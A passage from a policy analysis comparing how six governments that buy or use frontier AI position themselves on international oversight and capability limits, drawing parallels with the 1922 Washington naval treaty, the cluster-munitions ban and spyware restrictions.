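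That last clause is the closest any of the five governments has come to endorsing a limit. To carry it out, someone would have to measure models' capabilities, and states would have to agree that a sufficiently capable model concerns them all. But they could convene and then decide to do nothing. The leaders promised only to explore the institution, and they didn't ask anyone to slow down.

The UAE is the more telling case because it also belongs to Pax Silica, the American-led supply group it joined in January 2026. It signed a text stronger than anything Washington would accept, despite its commercial ties to the United States and its plans for AI in government.

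Foreign buyers asked for access when they acted most openly as customers. The G7 leaders met in France in June, just after the American export order had made Anthropic disable its two strongest models. *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (Rose, 2026) reported that the leaders proposed a "trusted partnership" to the heads of AI companies, hoping to share frontier models. A dependent customer would be expected to behave this way, and a freeze on progress would leave such a partnership intact.

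Merz also said at the G7 that Europe needed to catch up on technology. He therefore has a reason to dislike a cap that would keep Europe's companies in their current position. This concern for German and European industry would apply even if the German government had never used chatbots.

### France and Mistral

The French armed forces chose a domestic supplier, the Paris company Mistral. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* describes a three-year framework agreement, and says the armed forces ministry notified Mistral of the award in December 2025. The agreement covers models, assistants and document-processing tools, which the forces can run on their own premises or in a private cloud, keeping the data under French control. Public bodies attached to the ministry, including the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic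 service, may also use these products, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026).

A framework agreement usually sets the terms for a buyer's orders, and the buyer commits most of the money when it places them. Such an agreement can make a purchase sound larger than it is, as the Pentagon's contract ceilings can.

The French armed forces ministry had to choose between the most capable models and control over its data and supply. It chose control and bought from Mistral, whose models are less capable than the best American ones. The Pentagon wants both control and the newest model, and it can have both because the leading companies are American. A customer with a strong stake in the growth of AI capabilities would have found France's trade harder to accept.

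President Emmanuel Macron has long favoured international rules on AI, though he also worries about falling behind. Médias24's *G7 : Macron plaide pour une régulation de l'IA* reports that he called for better regulation at the G7 while warning against "non-cooperation between democracies". Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted that France was not among the first signatories of the September Call. This is weak evidence that France opposes oversight, because seven weeks later Macron produced his own text, which the Élysée published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

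Nine governments, including France and Britain, and nine companies, including Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* on 9 November. The full text (Government.nl, 2026) contains commitments to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to independent testing and to warnings about serious incidents. Macron summarized it as public risk assessments, shared alerts and accountability for developers, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*.

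Developers also promised to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, "including during training and internal use". A company that shut down a model during training would slow its own progress, but under the declaration, only the company can decide to do so. The signatories expect models to go on improving, since they want evaluation methods that "keep pace with advances" in capability. The declaration may be weak even as oversight. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought it lacked enforcement power.

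### China, DeepSeek and the UN

China's government buys AI on a large scale, but only a small part of its visible purchases involves frontier models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. The contracts cover AI of every kind. Of the 15 organisations that won the most contracts, 11 were state-owned companies or research institutes tied to defence.

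DeepSeek, a private company, drew worldwide attention for its models in January 2025. Taiwan News (2025), citing Reuters, reported that organisations affiliated with the People's Liberation Army named those models in about a dozen tenders that year. CSET's figures imply about 1,400 AI contracts a year, so a dozen would be less than 1%. The comparison is rough because tenders aren't awards, the two counts cover different years, and neither includes secret purchases. Reuters could not establish that all the products in its review had been built, The Jerusalem Post reported.

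Civilian use also spread quickly, with districts of Shenzhen and other local governments starting to add DeepSeek to their office systems in February 2025. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* covers the armed forces and the police, and describes defence companies winning contracts to develop AI tools. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models free, so a government can pay a contractor to build on them without paying DeepSeek. Chinese agencies may therefore depend on these models much more than records of payments to DeepSeek suggest. Copies that agencies have already downloaded would also keep working through a freeze, or even if the company collapsed.

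China has presented itself as the alternative to the United States on AI oversight. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI, possibly headquartered in Shanghai, according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. May Change Strategy in Its Battle With China*. China's foreign ministry regularly calls the UN the main channel for governing AI.

This support has not extended to an international limit on capability growth. On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) presents his remarks as a response to the American executives. Guo didn't expressly reject a slowdown. China had reason to distrust Amodei's proposal, because Anthropic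 also wanted Washington to stop selling advanced chips to China.

The next day a reporter asked him directly about the slowdown. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), Guo replied that the speed of AI's development made it more important to calibrate regulation and strengthen safeguards promptly, so that AI didn't get out of control. He mentioned a new version of China's AI safety framework and said that no single country or company could solve the problem alone. He offered international cooperation but did not say that models should improve more slowly.

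China does have one mild limit at home, which requires companies to register chatbots for the general public with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment before launching them. The regulator is largely concerned with political content, and the rule does not stop developers from training more capable models. Still, a government that already approves releases at home could more easily accept the same principle abroad than a compute cap.

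A cap would be harder for China to accept because foreign inspectors would need to look inside its data centres. Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* describes a Chinese approach that champions state control in the name of "sovereignty" while working through multilateral forums. A UN body that discusses AI, sets standards and shares AI's benefits fits that approach well and would give China many potential allies, but intrusive verification does not fit it. Just Security compared the American and Chinese action plans of July 2025 and found that both governments favoured acceleration, despite their differences.

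### The six governments compared

The table sets the five beside the United States.

| Government | Purchases and use | Suppliers | International oversight | Limits on capability growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Four defence agreements with a combined $800 million ceiling, civilian licences, about half a million near-daily users at the Pentagon | Domestic | Opposes it | Trump rejected a slowdown |
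| United Kingdom | Memoranda that commit no money, plus some licences | Mostly American | Supports it, signed the Paris Declaration | Has proposed none |
| Germany | A state government's assistant, and an OpenAI product on offer to public bodies | Domestic and American | Supports it, signed the September Call | Has proposed none, but would explore meetings at capability thresholds |
| UAE | Abu Dhabi's $3.5 billion programme, which covers much besides models | American and domestic | Supports it, signed the September Call | Same as Germany |
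| France | Three-year military framework agreement, with money committed mainly by order | Domestic | Supports it, led the Paris Declaration | Has proposed none |
| China | Military tenders and local-government use, total unknown | Domestic | Supports it through the UN | Has endorsed no slowdown, approves public chatbots at home |

None of the six governments has proposed an international limit on capability growth, so heavy and light buyers can't be compared by their support for one. That comparison would be the most important test of the argument.

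The six governments do differ on oversight, which only the United States opposes. It is probably also the heaviest buyer of frontier models, which fits the argument that purchases make states oppose limits. But if purchases had no effect and one of the six opposed oversight at random, there would still be a one in six chance, or about 17%, that it was the heaviest buyer. The United States also has the leading companies and the most capable models, and its president dislikes international bodies. Any of these would explain the pattern in the table equally well.

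Adding more states to the comparison would help less than it seems, because governments don't decide independently. Germany and France share the EU's AI law, and a leader who sees twenty others sign a declaration has a reason to join them. The purchases are also hard to rank. A British memorandum and a Chinese tender can't be measured in the same unit, and a government with few published contracts may be more secretive rather than buying less.

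Silence about limits is also ambiguous. Trump refused a slowdown when asked about one, but the silence of Burnham, Macron and Merz may mean that they oppose a cap, or that they think proposing one would drive away the United States and China, whose consent matters most. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain's G20 plan needs the support of both countries. A British draft written to win Trump's signature would leave out a compute cap even if Burnham supported one.

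### Whether leading suppliers matter more than purchases

The published signatures suggest that a country's lead in AI better predicts whether it declined to sign than how much AI its government buys. Britain and France signed the Paris Declaration, and Germany and the UAE signed the September Call. The United States and China, which have the most capable models, signed neither. Britain and the UAE both signed, although Britain's plans for AI in government are modest and Abu Dhabi's are large. China may also have stayed away because it preferred a text from the UN.

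A domestic supplier can affect a government's position even if it isn't a leading AI developer. In November 2023, during the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France and Germany joined Italy in proposing that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Mistral and Aleph Alpha had both lobbied against strict requirements. The French armed forces didn't sign their agreement with Mistral until two years later, so France was defending a company it hoped would grow rather than one its army relied on. France and Germany lost much of that argument, because the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, though it doesn't limit how capable models can be.

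Lobbying is a poor explanation for the American case, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all signed the Paris Declaration and the US government did not. The government was more hostile to oversight than several of the companies that lobbying would have led it to protect.

The race explains American reluctance fairly well, but it doesn't easily explain China's. In the simple model of a buyer's choice, a leader that expected to improve by 10 while its rival improved by 8 refused a mutual limit, because it would lose 16 and avoid costs (K) of only 12. Suppose China is that rival and makes the same forecast. With the same weights (u = 1 on absolute improvement, w = 3 on the lead), China would lose 8 + 3 × (8 − 10) = 2 from the limit, so it would accept.

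One side's loss in relative position is the other's gain, so when the two costs are added, the terms in w cancel and leave u(g + h), which is 18 here. Both governments can refuse only if that sum exceeds 2K, or 24, so rivalry alone can't make both refuse if they share a forecast. If both do refuse, they disagree about who will advance faster, expect cheating, or value better models for their own sake more than they fear them. Purchases could contribute to that preference for better models in both countries, and so could hopes of economic growth, which both governments mention far more often.

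American policy also changed under Trump, while the suppliers stayed the same. Biden's diplomats had supported international cooperation on safety, so a government can evidently do that even when the leading AI companies are based in its country.

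## Earlier treaties that limited what states were buying

No government has yet had to accept or reject a binding international limit on AI progress, but governments have faced limits on other things they bought. Battleships, cluster munitions and commercial spyware are useful comparisons because states were almost their only customers. If buying a technology usually turned a state against limits on it, the heaviest buyers should have resisted most. Their record is mixed, and the heaviest buyers of battleships wrote the limit themselves.

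### Battleships in Washington, 1921–22

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning large new battle fleets. The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, invited Britain, Japan, France and Italy to talks in Washington. The talks opened on 12 November 1921, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, and Hughes began by naming ships that the American, British and Japanese navies should each scrap.

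In February 1922 the five governments signed a treaty that allowed the United States and Britain about 500,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) each, Japan 300,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. EBSCO, a reference publisher, gives the exact American and British figure as 525,000 tons, but the ratio between the three largest navies is still 5:5:3. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*, a slide deck from a group that designs naval war games, puts the ships to be scrapped at more than 1.6 million tons. The five navies therefore gave up roughly as much tonnage as they kept, though some of the scrapped ships were unfinished.

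The scholarly encyclopedia 1914-1918-online describes the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as the first naval disarmament treaty to limit both the total tonnage of capital ships and their quality. No new capital ship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions the signatories agreed to build none for ten years. The treaty is the closest precedent for a cap on training compute because it restricted how good the next model of a weapon could be. It also had the same weakness, since designers used welded hulls and lighter engines to get more fighting power out of each permitted ton, much as better algorithms get more ability out of the same compute.

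The buyers mainly wanted to save money. By 1921 Japan's government was spending close to a third of its budget on the navy. Britain had large war debts, and in the United States Senator William Borah had been campaigning for cuts in naval construction. None of the three countries could safely stop building battleships alone, since a rival's new ships would outclass its old ones. Stopping together saved each of them a great deal of money and left their relative strength almost unchanged.

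The balance still took hard bargaining. Japan's naval staff wanted tonnage equal to 70% of America's, but Japan accepted 60% in return for a promise from the United States and Britain not to build new fortifications on most of their western Pacific islands. Japan also insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a nearly finished battleship on Hughes's scrap list, so the Americans kept two more ships and the British got permission to build two.

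Katō Kanji, the senior naval adviser in the Japanese delegation, opposed the lower ratio. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and head of the delegation, overruled him because he thought Japan could not win a building race against the United States. His department bought the ships, yet he argued for the limit, which would be surprising if officials simply defended their purchases.

Compliance was fairly easy to check even without inspectors, because battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreigners could watch. Checking a ship's exact size was harder, and some of Japan's later cruisers were well over their permitted weight.

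### Geneva in 1927 and the shipbuilders' lobbyist

The Washington treaty limited the size of cruisers, which are smaller and faster than battleships, but not how many a navy could have. Navies began to compete in cruisers instead. In 1927 President Calvin Coolidge called a conference in Geneva to limit their number as well. France and Italy declined to take part. Britain wanted about 70 cruisers, many of them small, to guard its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer and larger ones with heavier guns. The talks failed that August.

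Two years later William B. Shearer, a publicist who campaigned for a bigger American navy, sued three shipbuilding companies for $257,655 in unpaid fees. He claimed that they had paid him $25,000 and agreed to pay much more, according to Time's *National Affairs*. The Senate opened an inquiry. The Australian Press Association's *BIG NAVIES* reported that the president of one of the companies testified that they had paid Shearer about $46,750 in all. Congress expected a large cruiser to cost around $17 million at the time, so these payments were less than 0.3% of the price of one ship.

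Shearer spent six weeks in Geneva. According to Time's *ARMY & NAVY*, he used statistics to keep the British and American positions on cruiser tonnage apart and took credit when the conference failed. The journalist Drew Pearson, who had covered the talks, told the senators that Shearer was often with the naval experts and seemed to be a real influence against good relations between the two countries (Poverty Bay Herald's *U.S. NAVAL SCANDAL*, 1929). Viscount Bridgeman, Britain's former navy minister, complained that his assurance on American parity had been deliberately misrepresented (the newspaper report *AGAINST BRITAIN*).

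Shearer was more modest under oath. The Australian Press Association's *NAVAL PROPAGANDIST* reports that he told the committee that he did not claim to have broken up the conference and that no American delegate had wanted it to fail. He had a motive to exaggerate his success when suing for payment and to play it down in front of senators, so neither account is good evidence of how much influence he had.

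The conference would probably have failed even without Shearer, because the dispute over cruisers came from the two countries' different geography, including Britain's trade routes. The governments settled the dispute at another conference in London in 1930, after President Herbert Hoover and Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald had taken charge of much of the bargaining. The comparison with Geneva is imperfect, since the scandal had by then embarrassed the opponents of a deal. The shipbuilders also do not seem to have made Geneva their priority. The same witness said that the industry had spent $143,000 to get a merchant shipping law passed in 1928, about three times what Shearer received. Charles Schwab, chairman of Bethlehem Steel, called hiring him "most unwise" and said he had learned of it only many months later (the Australian Press Association's *BIG NAVY PROPAGANDA*).

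The naval officers may have mattered more. A congressman, J. V. McClintic, alleged that some of them had called the failed conference the most successful ever held. He also accused Admiral Hilary Jones, the chief American naval adviser, of cooperating with Shearer. Hoover rejected the charge against Jones in *Telegram Denying Association of Admiral Hilary Jones With William B. Shearer*. In 1922 politicians had overruled the officers who wanted the ships. At Geneva such officers had a large part in the negotiation and, if McClintic was right, some were content to see it fail. That would make Geneva the best example in these cases of premise 4, that the users' interest reaches the negotiators.

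### Cluster munitions, with and without a ban

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets. Some fail to explode and can kill civilians years later. Talks on these weapons failed in 2006 in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum that later took up autonomous weapons. Norway then gathered willing states outside that forum, and in 2008 they agreed on the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its members may not use, make, transfer or keep these weapons and must destroy their stocks.

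Britain had used cluster munitions in Iraq and at first wanted to ban only older types, keeping newer ones that were supposed to leave few duds. That position became harder to defend after Israel fired similar bomblets into Lebanon in 2006 and many failed to explode. In May 2008 Prime Minister Gordon Brown gave up the exemption for newer types despite reluctance in the defence ministry, and Britain had destroyed its stocks by the end of 2013.

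The United States did not join the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The Heritage Foundation's *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions* argues that the weapons remain militarily useful, that armies can use them lawfully, and that many other major users and producers have not joined either. Campaigners reply that the weapons date from the Cold War, when armies expected to face large formations of tanks, and that today they hinder the troops who use them (Cluster Munition Coalition).

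Joining the Convention on Cluster Munitions required Britain to renounce the weapons, but it had precision weapons to use instead, which limited what it gave up. The convention also allows members to fight alongside allies that have not joined. Britain could therefore still rely on the United States, which kept its cluster munitions and had no stronger ally of its own to rely on.

Owning cluster munitions makes a state less likely to join the convention banning them, but doesn't determine whether it joins. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Assessing the likelihood of the 77 non-signatories joining the CCM* counts 43 states with known or suspected stocks among the 77 that had not signed, or 56%. The other 34 stayed out even though they apparently had no stocks to give up. Around 40 states that once held stocks have joined and destroyed them, so owners have split about evenly.

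Karlas (2023), in *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons*, studied what does predict whether and when states ratify this convention, the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, and the older treaty on conventional weapons. He used survival analysis, which estimates what hastens or delays an event. Democracies ratify more readily, and so do states in regions where many others have ratified, while states in dangerous regions ratify late or never. These effects can be stronger or weaker depending on how much the particular treaty would reduce a state's security.

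Karlas's result bears directly on AI, because a threatened state has reason both to buy a weapon and to refuse a ban on it. Rivalry with China could likewise explain why Washington buys frontier AI and why it opposes limits. In the Coalition's count, 21 of the 77 non-signatories cited regional security. Lithuania had no stocks to protect, but its government feared Russia, and in March 2025 it became the first state to leave the convention.

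### Spyware and the governments that buy it

Commercial spyware lets a customer break into a phone remotely, read its messages and switch on its microphone. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) found that at least 74 governments bought spyware or digital forensics tools between 2011 and 2023. The British government estimates that about 100 countries now have access to such intrusion tools, according to Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026).

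The United States bought commercial spyware before restricting it. The FBI tested Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, in 2020 and 2021. By the end of 2021, the Commerce Department had put NSO on a trade blacklist. In March 2023, President Biden restricted the government's own purchases through *Executive Order 14093*, which bars agencies from using commercial spyware that poses significant security risks to the United States or significant risks of misuse by foreign governments. Officials must certify each product, and they can waive the ban for up to a year in extraordinary circumstances if no feasible alternative exists.

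Biden justified the order partly on human rights grounds and partly as self-protection, because foreign governments had used these tools against American officials. The United States also gave up fairly little, since the order covers only software that companies supply commercially, not hacking tools that American agencies had built themselves. A poorer government without its own hacking tools would have lost much more by adopting the same rule.

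Britain and France have tried to spread similar restraint since 2024 through a series of talks called the Pall Mall Process. Its voluntary code for governments (Pall Mall Process, 2025) recommends that they vet suppliers, supervise their own use and explore ways to exclude irresponsible companies from public contracts. Twenty-five states supported the code in April 2025, including the United States under Trump, and two more have since joined. Several were known spyware customers, including Poland, Hungary and Greece, which all signed after scandals over its use at home.

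Even if all 27 were customers, they would be only about a quarter of the roughly 100 countries with access. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*, reports that Israel and India, where important suppliers are based, do not take part, and neither does Spain. The article quotes Alexandra Paulus, a researcher in Berlin, who doubts that governments with weaker armed forces and intelligence services would accept any mechanism to hold them to the code, because they consider the tools they buy important to their security.

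On 11 November 2026 participants in the Pall Mall Process added guidelines for companies. Suppliers should vet customers, build in safeguards and stop selling when serious misuse is a credible risk. Only 14 of the 43 governments at the conference endorsed the guidelines, including the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan (Martin 2026, *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*). The guidelines carry no penalties. *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks 2026) quotes campaigners who had wanted compulsory kill switches and binding conditions on government purchases.

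Signing the code has constrained buyers little so far. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* cites a Ukrainian study that found little evidence that any signatory had changed its behaviour. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN special rapporteur whom Panagiotopoulos interviewed, thinks the process helps to normalise spyware. On her reading, a government can sign to make its purchases look respectable. She seems at least partly right, since the code treats the use of spyware against serious crime and threats to national security as legitimate.

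American restraint has also weakened. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with the spyware company Paragon in September 2024, and the Biden administration suspended it the next month to check whether the contract complied with the order. The Trump administration revived it in August 2025, according to a letter from Senator Gary Peters published by the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2026). In December 2025 the Treasury lifted sanctions on three people linked to Predator, another spyware tool. The Paragon contract ended in January 2026, and NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026) reports that the government denies any remaining tie to the company. But in April ICE's acting director told Congress he had approved the use of a commercial spyware tool, which he did not name. ICE (2026) said its parent department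 complied with all the requirements of Biden's order.

The order is still in force, and an agency that wanted the product found a way to buy it under the order's terms. Trump's diplomats rejected "global governance" of AI but in the same period signed two international texts on another technology that American agencies use. Both texts were voluntary and came from a small group of mostly friendly states, which probably explains the difference better than the technology does.

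### When buyers accepted a limit

Four conditions made it easier for buyers to accept limits. The table shows which of them were present in each case, based on the most willing buyer.

| Condition | Battleships, 1922 | Cluster munitions, Britain | Spyware, US order | A limit on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product costs the buyer a lot | Yes | No | No | No |
| Others can check compliance | Mostly | Partly, as stocks are destroyed | Hardly | For large data centres, much less for research |
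| The buyer has a substitute | Cruisers, carriers and aircraft | Precision weapons | Its own hacking tools | Existing models |
| The balance with rivals survives | Yes, by a fixed ratio | Yes, with allied protection | Barely affected | Only if China takes part |

These conditions are tentative because they come from a handful of cases picked because some buyer accepted a limit. The failure at Geneva helps test them. The buyers were the same as in Washington, warships were still expensive, and foreigners could still count them. But the two sides could not agree on what equality meant, because one large cruiser suited one navy and two small ones suited the other.

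The United States and China would find it harder to agree on limits for AI than the naval powers did for fleets. Tonnage was a crude measure of a fleet, but every state could use it, and AI has no equivalent that works as well. A fixed ratio of AI chips might come closest, but China would have as much reason to resent a smaller share as Japan did. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the naval treaties, which lapsed two years later. A single compute cap for all states would avoid giving any of them a smaller share, but it would require the leader to give up any chance of extending its lead.

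In all three successful cases, the buyers had a substitute. Frontier AI meets that condition better than one might expect, because a compute cap would let the Pentagon keep the models it already has, whereas Britain had to destroy its cluster munitions. Those models would still be a poor replacement for any later ones the Pentagon had planned around.

However, the strongest motive for the 1922 naval treaty, saving money, is missing for frontier AI. The treaty's signatories saved a large part of their budgets, while the Pentagon initially committed about $8 million to its four frontier AI agreements and would save almost nothing from a limit. Fear of the technology could replace that motive. Biden restricted spyware partly because others had used it against American officials, and the Trump administration became more interested in testing AI models once one of them could break into government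 networks.

All of these comparisons fail because frontier AI has a large civilian market. Only governments order battleships, so construction stopped when five governments stopped ordering them. Frontier AI companies get most of their money from businesses, consumers and investors, so they would release their next models more or less on schedule even if every public agency cancelled its licences. To limit AI progress, a government would have to regulate private companies and let inspectors into data centres that also serve banks and hospitals.

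The 1922 naval limits hurt shipbuilders, their workers and some admirals, but saved the treasury money. A cap on AI would instead hurt shareholders and every business that had counted on better models. Suppliers have also responded differently. American shipbuilders paid a man to help prevent a naval limit in 1927, whereas the heads of the leading AI companies asked for a limit on AI in September 2026 and the government turned them down.
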